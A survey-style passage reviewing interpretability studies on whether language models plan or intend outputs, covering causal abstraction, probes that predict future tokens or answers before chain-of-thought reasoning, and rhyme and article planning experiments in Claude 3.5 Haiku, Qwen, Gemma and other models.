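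Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple model of the task has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The model then outputs the other person's name. In a second sentence, Tom and Ana find the mango and Tom gives it away, so the variable records "first". If researchers copy that value into the simple model while it processes the first sentence, the model treats Juana as the giver and answers "Kristi".

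The network should do the same when researchers copy in the matching part of its activations. This prediction is demanding because the network would normally answer "Juana" to the first sentence and "Ana" to the second. The percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer measures how well the two models match.

The difficulty is in finding the matching part. Researchers use a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to rearrange an activation so that some of its entries stand for the variable. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two sentences, the edited activation is

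h = φ⁻¹(φ(h₁), with the chosen entries replaced by those of φ(h₂)).

In most studies φ is linear, which in effect means that it rotates the activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. They mainly assume that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it. A powerful enough map can then identify the input, compute the algorithm's output, and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output. The match then reflects the map's computation rather than the network's, as can also happen with an overly flexible probe.

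Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice by using a flexible map to match the simple model perfectly to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once a model was fully trained. That seems to favour linear maps, but the researchers say they cannot formally justify preferring them, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself. Testing on new material was a better safeguard, because the flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from training.

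The same problem would affect a claim about goals. A researcher could draw a simple model in which a variable called "goal" determines what the system writes, and a flexible enough map might match that model to a network that has nothing like a goal.

### What a convincing causal test contains

To show that a decoded signal makes a model write "accountant", a researcher should first find the signal on one set of sentences with a simple method. Then, keeping the signal's definition fixed, she should predict how each intervention on it will change the model's output on new sentences with different wording. The same method should find much less in a network with random weights, because otherwise the method itself may be creating the effect.

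She should then raise and lower the signal in small steps, within its range on ordinary sentences. The probability of "accountant" should rise or fall steadily, while equally large changes in unrelated directions should have little effect. If the signal stands for the occupation, related behaviour should also change, such as how the model describes the person's work when asked. The effect should largely persist when she holds later neurons within their usual ranges.

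If removing the signal doesn't change behaviour, the researcher needs evidence that the experiment could have detected a change. She could get it by removing a known cause and showing that behaviour does change, as the 2016 monkey study did with brain area MT. She should also measure what later layers contribute before and after the removal, since they may have compensated for the lost signal and hidden its effect.

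A signal can pass all these tests without being an intention. Of the areas in the monkey experiments, MT has the clearest causal influence on judgements of motion. Silencing MT makes these judgements much worse, and stimulating it shifts them. But MT's activity carries evidence about the moving pattern, and evidence that the pattern is moving left is not an intention to look left. Even a state directed at an outcome could cause that outcome by accident, as the climber's wish to save himself loosened his grip.

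## How much of a model's output can be predicted before it is written?

Researchers have decoded upcoming output from inside language models, ranging from the next few words to the answer at the end of a long piece of reasoning. Some of them describe these results as evidence that models plan. But text can be predictable for simpler reasons, so the strength of this evidence depends largely on the baseline each probe is compared with.

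### From the next few tokens to the whole response

When the model GPT-J reads "Madison Square Garden is located in", it continues with "New York City". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether the activation at "in", from which the model predicts "New", also carries information about "York" and "City". Their best method copied that single activation into another run of GPT-J, with a specially trained prompt in place of the original text, and let the model continue. At the best layer, this method predicted later tokens with about 48 per cent accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for guessing from how often pairs of tokens occur together. The tests covered up to three tokens beyond the next one.

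The test favoured predictable text, because it used only passages where GPT-J had guessed the next token correctly. The method also supplied the tokens in between, so the model already had "New" when it had to produce "York". Accuracy for the token after next was 26 per cent when GPT-J was least sure of its next token and 95 per cent when it was nearly certain.

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode a whole paragraph from a model's activations at the line break before it. They trained a linear map to turn the activations of Llama-3.2-3B into a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, which a second program converted into text. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the decoded paragraphs averaged 0.55 against what the model wrote. Paragraphs the model wrote with no context scored 0.20, and those it wrote after seeing only the first five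 tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50. When the model wrote the paragraph a second time with the full context, it scored 0.82. The decoded text matched at least the general subject area in 76 per cent of cases but shared moderately detailed content in only 3 per cent.

The weaker baselines had no access to the prompt or the earlier paragraphs, and a reader who had seen those could often guess the subject of the next one. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the paragraph the model had worked out in advance. In another test, the researchers gave consecutive paragraphs unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and decoded the activations of Gemma-2-9B token by token. Before the line break, the decoded text hardly resembled the second paragraph, with a similarity of 0.12, but at the line break the similarity rose to 0.48. The model seems to have represented the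 next topic strongly only when it was about to start on it.

The most ambitious claims concern whole responses. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small neural networks to predict six properties of a response from the activations at the end of the prompt:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- the final choice in a multiple-choice question
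- whether an answer would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts

The experiments used versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes' predictions of length and the number of reasoning steps correlated with the true values, and their other predictions beat random guessing. The probes also worked on datasets they had not been trained on, though less well for length and reasoning steps. They predicted length much better than the models themselves did when asked.

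Dong and colleagues define planning so that a successful probe is enough to show it, and they leave the question of causation to future work. Hanna and Ameisen, who require a causal role, repeated the animal experiment, in which the model reads the first sentence of a story and must continue it with a sentence that introduces a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, a probe choosing among the four most common animals reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, compared with at most 0.25 for random guessing. The F1 score penalises both misses and false alarms.

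They then paired prompts that led to different animals and, at every layer, replaced the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If these activations had determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and most of the time the animal didn't change. The wording before the animal also showed no sign of having been chosen to fit it. One sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" would have suited a squirrel just as well.

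This is good evidence that what the probe detected did not determine the model's choice. The model may still have stored the choice at earlier tokens in the prompt, which the experiment left unchanged, and used it when processing later tokens. The experiment also tested only one of the six properties. But a simpler explanation fits the results: the opening of a story makes some animals more likely than others, the activations reflect that opening, and the model picks an animal when it reaches the point of naming one.

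### Predictability without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens. The model doesn't need to plan any of them, because each number follows from the one before.

The prompt can also reveal a property of the response. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe could predict the length of a model's reasoning in a task called Parity, where the model has to say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The model goes through the list one digit at a time, so a longer list leads to longer reasoning, and the probe could have just detected the length of the list. The probe did much worse in a task where the amount of reasoning depended on the distance between two points in a network.

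A model's output is also partly predictable because information computed for the present token often remains useful later. To choose the next word in a story set in a hospital, it helps a model to represent the setting as medical, and the same information helps it predict words in the following sentences. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call such information "breadcrumbs" and distinguish it from "pre-caching", in which a model computes information for the sake of later tokens even though it is no use for the present one.

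Ordinary training can produce both. It reduces the total prediction error, or loss,

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ,

where ℓⱼ is the error at position j. Since attention lets position j use what the model computed at an earlier position i, training also adjusts the computation at i to reduce ℓⱼ. Wu and colleagues removed this influence, so that training adjusted the computation at each position only to reduce the error at that position. Later positions could still use whatever earlier ones had left behind, but nothing in training encouraged the earlier ones to prepare for them. The difference in loss between this "myopic" model and an ordinary one therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

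The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model read a series of random numbers and, at unpredictable moments, had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and output the sum. The network was too small to calculate all ten values at once. The ordinary model learned to calculate each value as its number arrived and performed almost perfectly, while the myopic model did little better than one that always answered zero.

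With ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 after normal training, 3.40 after myopic training, and 5.33 when it could see only the current token. Seeing earlier text therefore reduced the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of that reduction, so breadcrumbs account for most of the benefit at this scale. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in tests of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so pre-caching may matter considerably more in today's much larger models.

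Even pre-caching differs from planning what to write. In the artificial task, the model stored values for possible later use, not to produce any particular output.

### What 80 per cent accuracy is worth

Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text can change what its accuracy means. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests and uses a search tool for half of them. In 600 cases the wording makes the choice obvious, as when a user asks for today's weather or for a synonym of "happy". In the other 400, the wording gives a simple classifier no clue. The text classifier gets the 600 obvious cases right and half of the rest by luck:

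(600 + 200) / 1,000 = 80 per cent.

A probe that is also right 80 per cent of the time may have learned nothing beyond what the wording reveals, even though guessing would be right only 50 per cent of the time. A better probe might get all 600 obvious cases right, along with 80 per cent of the 400 whose wording doesn't reveal the choice. Its overall accuracy would be (600 + 320) / 1,000 = 92 per cent, and the whole 12-point lead would come from those 400 cases.

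How much a model's activations add to the text of a question depends on what is being predicted. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe of the model's activations detected with 98.2 per cent accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. Classifiers that used only the text reached 94.0 to 95.2 per cent, because the questions mentioned the year. The activations added at most about 3 percentage points in predicting whether an answer would be correct, but they beat the text by 7.4 points in predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up.

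Two classifiers can be equally accurate without relying on the same information, since each may succeed where the other fails. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the performance of the baseline, the activations, and the two combined, along with how much the activations add to the baseline.

Even if a probe predicts the output better than a text classifier does, that doesn't show that the model has made a choice. Before the model writes anything, its activations depend entirely on the prompt and the fixed weights, so a sufficiently capable reader of the prompt could in principle match any probe. Outperforming a simple classifier shows that the model has already worked out something the classifier could not, which might be a decision or just a better understanding of the question. The result also depends on which text classifier is used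 for comparison. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations predicted the correctness of answers better than a classifier based on word frequencies, but not better than every method that used the visible text.

### Answers decoded before the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If a probe can predict the answer before the reasoning starts, the reasoning may only justify a conclusion the model has already reached. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether such early prediction is possible in five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They took the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and used the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to predict the final answer.

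The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was at least 0.98 when the models had to spot anachronisms or judge whether social behaviour was acceptable, 0.81 to 0.96 when they judged whether statements about sports were plausible, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most on logical deduction, and the answer was easiest to decode on the tasks where the models least needed to reason.

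Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction, which reversed answers more often than steering equally hard in random directions. In one case, the model justified its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. However, the researchers added the direction at every token, including those of the final answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly instead of changing something fixed beforehand.

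Other results from the same study suggest that the answers were not firmly settled. When the researchers replaced the reasoning on the anachronism task with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half the time, even though the original answer had been almost perfectly decodable. The software also chose tokens partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can start from identical activations and end in different answers. Those activations can therefore encode at most a strong leaning. The brain scans raised the same problem of telling a bias from a decision.

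Cox and colleagues suggest that their probes detect general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a representation of the answer. If so, the signal represents a property of the sentence the model was asked about, and influences the answer the way a belief would.

Before Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B began reasoning, probes built by Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted whether the models would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. The AUC dropped early in the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early and late readings agreed in over 80 per cent of cases, so in the rest the apparent decision changed along the way. One benchmark mixed requests that matched an available tool with requests that did not, so the prompt alone often reveals what a competent model will do.

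Their steering was specific, since a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed whether the models called a tool. Steering also produced some strange reasoning. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Here too, the researchers applied the direction throughout the writing, so the experiment shows that the direction affects the choice, but not that its value before the reasoning begins does.

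Two studies with text baselines differed on whether a model's choice can be decoded before it reasons. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) predicted from the first token of the reasoning whether a model would refuse a request. The score was about 0.95 for Olmo3-7B-Think and 0.90 for Phi-4-Reasoning, while the text baselines scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that had to choose whether to intervene or hold back. When the model was going to reason first, its activations added little to what could be predicted from the text. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the same point in the prompt had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text. Whether a model's answer can be decoded this early therefore seems to depend on the choice and on whether the model has to answer immediately.

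### The answer or just the next word

A probe that seems to detect a model's final answer may instead be detecting the word the model is about to write. The two are the same whenever the answer comes next. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated them using puzzles with several candidate answers, since a model often mentions a wrong candidate while reasoning before it reaches the right one. At the token just before such a mention, one probe was trained to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

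For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 23.4 per cent, and the second only 22.1 per cent, against a baseline of 18.6 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. In Qwen3.5-4B's conclusion, the final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it there. Accuracy was 18.2 per cent sixteen tokens before the answer, 39.3 per cent four tokens before, and 85.7 per cent one token before.

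Han and colleagues also found the opposite result when Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions. There, a different kind of probe decoded the final answer much better than the next candidate the model would mention. The model, the task and the probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so the researchers can't say which of them reversed the result. Their attempts to change the answers by intervention failed their own checks, so the study provides no causal evidence either way.

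Xu and colleagues help explain the difference by comparing 12 tasks. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on the tasks. Their probe passed an activation through a small network and then through the model's own final step, which produces token probabilities. On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe picked up some information about the answer within the first few tokens of the reasoning.

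On tasks that require many dependent steps, the answer could be decoded from the model's activations only at the end. In the Parity task, the probability of the correct answer decoded from the smaller model's activations was 0.51 after the model had counted the second-to-last digit, about the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.97 after the last. The whole list was in the prompt, so the correct answer was fixed from the start, but the model had to work through the list to find it. Without written reasoning, the models could do little better than guess.

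The early signals on easier tasks were also less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that these signals reflect a rough impression of the answer and not a plan for reaching it. The signals can still help decide when to skip the reasoning. When the researchers skipped it wherever confidence in the early signal was high, 16.2 per cent of the common-sense questions needed no reasoning, and Qwen3-32B's average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

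### Paths the model does not take

These results depend on probes, which may miss information or compute some of it themselves. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) used a different method on small models they trained for the purpose. They compressed groups of activations into a limited set of codes and counted which codes occurred together to estimate how much information one code carries about another. They then compared the code for the model's processing of the prompt with the codes for the activations from which it later generated each token. The absolute values depend on the compression, so only comparisons within a task are meaningful.

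When the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial level after ten tokens. It lasted much longer when the models had to find a path from a start to a goal through a network of points. On the shorter puzzles, the prompt activations carried more information about the second point along the path than about the first. This is consistent with the models working backwards from the goal, though the second point may also have been easier to determine. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which reviews this study and that of Xu and colleagues, also concludes that how far ahead one can decode depends on the task.

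Each path-finding puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy path that shared no points with them. When the models solved a puzzle, their activations on the prompt contained six to eight times as much information about the untaken correct path as about the decoy. On longer puzzles, the ratio was between 1.4 and 1.9. The models may have been weighing both correct paths, or they may only have registered which paths reached the goal. Either way, a decoder applied to these activations could recover a path the model would not write.

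## When is an early signal a plan?

Rhyming couplets are a convenient place to look for plans in a language model. The second line has to make sense and rhyme with the end of the first. A model could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could choose the rhyming word first and write a line that leads up to it. The finished couplet might be the same either way, so researchers have to examine the model's activations, and change them, to find out which happened.

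### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. A simple transcoder takes the vector h that enters this part, converts it into a much longer list z, and uses z to predict what comes out:

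z = f(W₁h + b₁), predicted output = W₂z + b₂.

Training keeps nearly all the entries of z at zero for any input. Each entry, called a feature, therefore tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The version for Haiku had 30 million features. Lindsey and colleagues traced which features influenced which others, then tested these findings by intervening on Haiku itself.

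Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the rhyming sound, active at the word "it", had activated them. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose "rabbit" only at the end of the line, where it both rhymed and made sense. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

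The word "like" disappeared along with the word "rabbit". In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". So the representation of the last word had influenced an earlier word.

The researchers also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthening "green" at each token in turn, which changed the last word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" in one run and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" in another. One published sample ends with "hare" after an injection of "rabbit", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

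Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan. They also say their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they present the successes. Haiku's weights are private, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in models they can download.

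### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen based a definition of planning on the couplet result, with two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to write that word later than the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

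Their example of forward planning alone is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" probably didn't affect the choice of "is".

The choice between "a" and "an" is a convenient test of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen wrote descriptions of 108 professions and 350 objects, and put one completed example before each. Of the 458 answers, 105 needed "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so they scored "a" and "an" separately.

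They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five chose "a" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never wrote "an". The 4- and 8-billion models sometimes wrote "an" when it was correct, and the 14-billion model did so in more than 80 per cent of those cases.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" in "Someone who handles financial records is". These activated features that promote the word itself, which in turn activated features that promote "an". To test this chain, the researchers set the features for the planned word to zero in sentences the models had got right, and the correct article became less likely. They then multiplied the same features by five in sentences the models had got wrong, which made the correct article much more likely.

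Both effects appeared almost entirely in sentences that needed "an". The models write "a" by default, so the planned word affects their choice mainly when it requires "an". Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have the mechanism but don't use it reliably. When these models failed on "an", far fewer features for the planned word were active than when they succeeded. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help.

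These interventions do not exclude a simpler explanation. A feature adds a vector to the activations, and the model's last step compares the final activation with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. If the vector for the "accountant" feature happened to resemble the token vector for "an", boosting the feature would favour "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by changing the planning features while freezing all the others, so that only the direct route remained. Ablation then did much less harm, and boosting lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features.

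The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case there is nothing to plan. A second task makes this less likely. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should continue with "is 1", which is hardly a stock phrase. The smallest models wrote things like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use the answer to choose the verb. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always wrote "is" when they should have, and interventions on features for the number changed the verb.

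The mechanism did not appear everywhere. When the models had to choose between "el" and "la" in Spanish, few features for the planned noun were active and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, the noun determines which measure word comes before it, much as English uses "loaf" for bread and "head" for cattle. Swapping the features for the planned noun between ten Chinese sentences produced the expected measure word in about 20 per cent of cases in the smallest models and 52 per cent in the largest.

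### Couplets in Qwen

These tasks require a model to account for only one word beyond the next. To test a longer span, Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent of the couplets with an exact rhyme.

The model usually seemed to work out the rhyme late in the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and made the model attend to the end of the first line, where the rhyming sound was represented. When the researchers strengthened these features near the start of the second line, the rhyme came more than two tokens early. Sometimes the model kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

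They then weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Since these models found a rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time without interference, this is fairly good evidence of forward planning, at least for a sound.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from each line written under steering and had the model supply it again, still under steering. If the line had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily than when completing the original line. It did about equally well with both, so although steering had changed the earlier words, the changes made the new rhyme no easier to find. The results for the two largest models slightly favoured backward planning.

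Some couplets showed planning over a few words, so that a feature for "night" might be active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer models that were continuing simple children's stories, they sometimes got phrases like "a recurring dream", in which the adjective fits the noun that follows. But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of cases produced coherent text that contained the target word and adapted to it.

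### Planning in 23 models

By contrast, *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes implicit planning as a universal mechanism, based on tests of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models.

The method needs no transcoder. It steered each model from one rhyme to another using a difference between average activations, measured and applied at a single token near the end of the first line.

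After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Under steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct one did without steering, except in the models that were worst at rhyming.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model complete the rest. One fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended with "trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the model still tends to supply a word with the right sound without the first line, the remaining words of the second line must be leading towards it. All 23 models did so more often than chance. When a model had been steered towards a new rhyme, the lines it wrote led to that rhyme almost as often as ordinary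 lines led to theirs.

A shared topic could have the same effect without a plan. First lines that end in "-ight" are often about night or light, so the steering vector may encode that subject as well as the sound. A second line about the sky would then tend to end in "light" or "night" because of its subject. Comparing the results with how often other rhymes appear by chance doesn't rule out this explanation.

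Maar and colleagues also asked questions whose answers took different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering towards the other noun shifted the choice of article in the expected direction in all 23 models. Their prompts contained two worked examples, one with each article, which may have made the task easier than Hanna and Ameisen's version.

A small experiment with Gemma3 27B is more persuasive because it separates the answer from the word before it. The model was asked how many keys were left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and had to continue from "Now there". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93 per cent of runs and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have changed the represented answer as well as the verb. This was a favourable example. Across all questions whose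 answer was 3, steering changed the answer only 9 per cent of the time.

### A plan or a misread first line

Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by steering at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The location matters because the model has to rhyme with the last word. If steering makes the rest of the network process "wing" as a word ending in "-ight", the model may be rhyming with the wrong word, as a person might after mishearing the first line.

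*Where's the Plan?* reports patching experiments on 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the first lines ended with "fright" and "fear". The researchers copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line then ended with a word that rhymes with "fear", such as "appear".

Patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in most models with at least 3 billion parameters, but patching the line break changed it substantially only in Gemma-3-27B. When the researchers replaced the activations at the line break in every layer, that model switched rhymes in 67 per cent of runs, and no other model did so in more than 7 per cent. Yet probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in many of these models, especially the largest in each family.

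In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stopped working around layer 30, where patching the line break started to work. Five components of the attention mechanism carried most of the information from one position to the other. The evidence comes from only five pairs of prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. At the most effective single layer, the success rate was 63 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48 to 78. The experiment measured only the final rhyme, so it does not show whether Gemma used the information to choose the words leading up to it.

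Haiku's result is harder to explain as a misreading. Injecting "green" had an effect at the line break but not at the word "it", and the injected feature stood for a particular word rather than a sound.

An intervention that works at only one position can also be misleading. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku experiment in Gemma 2 2B. The second couplet of one poem began "She wandered in the dark about", and the model was completing "And found a hidden passage". Suppressing features for the sound "-out" and injecting "around" raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46 per cent, but only when applied at the last token. This resembles the sharp peak in Haiku, but the model was about to write the rhyming word, so there were no words left to plan before it. In a revised version of the paper, Jacopin reports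 that the same intervention at the line break had no effect.

### Planning in computer code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) proposes criteria intended to work for any text. A feature counts as part of a plan for a later token if it passes two tests. First, its vector must strongly promote that token, ranking it among the top few in the vocabulary. Second, subtracting the vector must change the next token, change at least one token between the next token and the planned one, and remove the planned token from the output.

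Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed both tests. Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before the model wrote the word, apparently because the sound of "grab it" and the idea of compulsion in "had to" both made it more likely. Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation.

They then examined 60 basic Python problems that the model could solve, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one problem, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers as item 1. A feature for "1" was active just before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote "1".

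The criteria require the intermediate tokens to change, but they don't require the original ones to have helped lead to the planned token. Damaging the model's computation can therefore satisfy the criteria. The researchers excluded cases where the output became nonsense, as well as planned tokens that already appeared in the prompt.

At least one of the remaining cases is doubtful. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the earliest feature in the supposed plan for a "2" in the formula was active at the word "find" in the instructions. A model's activations at a word depend only on that word and the ones before it. At "find", the model had not yet read what it was supposed to find, so this feature could not have been a plan for that formula.

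### Where the disagreement comes from

The couplet studies used different tests as well as different models.

| Study | Models | What the test required | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changing a word's features at the line break changes the last word and the words before it | Planned words in about half of poems |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | The steered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does | Forward planning, little backward planning |
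| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32 billion | The second line leads to the rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line | Planning in all models |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Removing a feature for a later word changes the words before it and removes the word | Improvisation in the one couplet reported |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, up to 70 billion | Changing the line break changes the rhyme | Reliance on the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |

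Much of the conflict between Maar and colleagues and *Where's the Plan?* is about definitions. Both found that intervening at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma3 27B but not in the Qwen or Llama models, and *Where's the Plan?* got the same result with steering instead of patching. They disagree about whether a model has a plan when its rhyme depends on activations at the last word of the first line. If any stored property of a later word counts as a plan, it does. If a plan must include something the model worked out beyond what it was given to rhyme with, steering at that position is not enough to show one.

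Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen all tested Qwen-3 models, so differences in method explain more of the gap between their results than differences between models do. Beating chance is easier than preparing for a new rhyme better than the original line did. Hanna and Ameisen also used a rule of thumb to select rhyme features, which missed many of them, so their steering may have been too weak to reveal some backward planning.

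The content of the plan matters too. Haiku represented particular words, whereas most experiments on open models concerned sounds. A model can build a line towards "rabbit", for example with a comparison to a hungry animal, but "-ight" gives it almost no guidance on how to begin the line. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the words "light" and "night", they changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

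Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. *Where's the Plan?* applied the same procedure to all 14 models, and only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and didn't rely on it.

### What the tests leave out

When people plan, they often compare several options. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active in Haiku at the line break, but the experiments do not show that Haiku compared them. It may have written towards whichever was more active. In 70 per cent of the sampled cases it ended the line with an injected word, even when the word did not rhyme, so it did not reliably reject unsuitable targets, perhaps because the intervention was stronger than any ordinary influence. Nainani and colleagues describe "competing plans" in a version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction training, which had features for both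 a correct and an incorrect symbol in the tetrahedral formula. When they suppressed the incorrect one, the model produced the right formula. This shows that the two signals competed, which can happen without the model assessing either one.

Plans for longer tasks also contain subgoals. Someone planning a trip needs a visa, and getting the visa requires a photograph. In these experiments, a representation of a word influenced an article, a verb or a phrase, with no subgoal in between. There is also little sign of a general planning mechanism that could assemble longer chains of subgoals. Hanna and Ameisen found different circuits for articles and couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that Gemma2 9B used different attention components for rhymes and for answers to questions.

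Hanna and Ameisen's results provide a little evidence about revision. When they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30 to 40 per cent of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". In the counting task, they supplied "is" where several animals were left. The small models still gave the right number, but the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters often wrote "1", which agreed with the verb but was wrong. By contrast, Gemma3 27B never wrote "1" when Maar and colleagues supplied "is" in their example. Neither experiment tested whether a model can keep its target and find a new way to reach it, which would make such a plan more like an intention.

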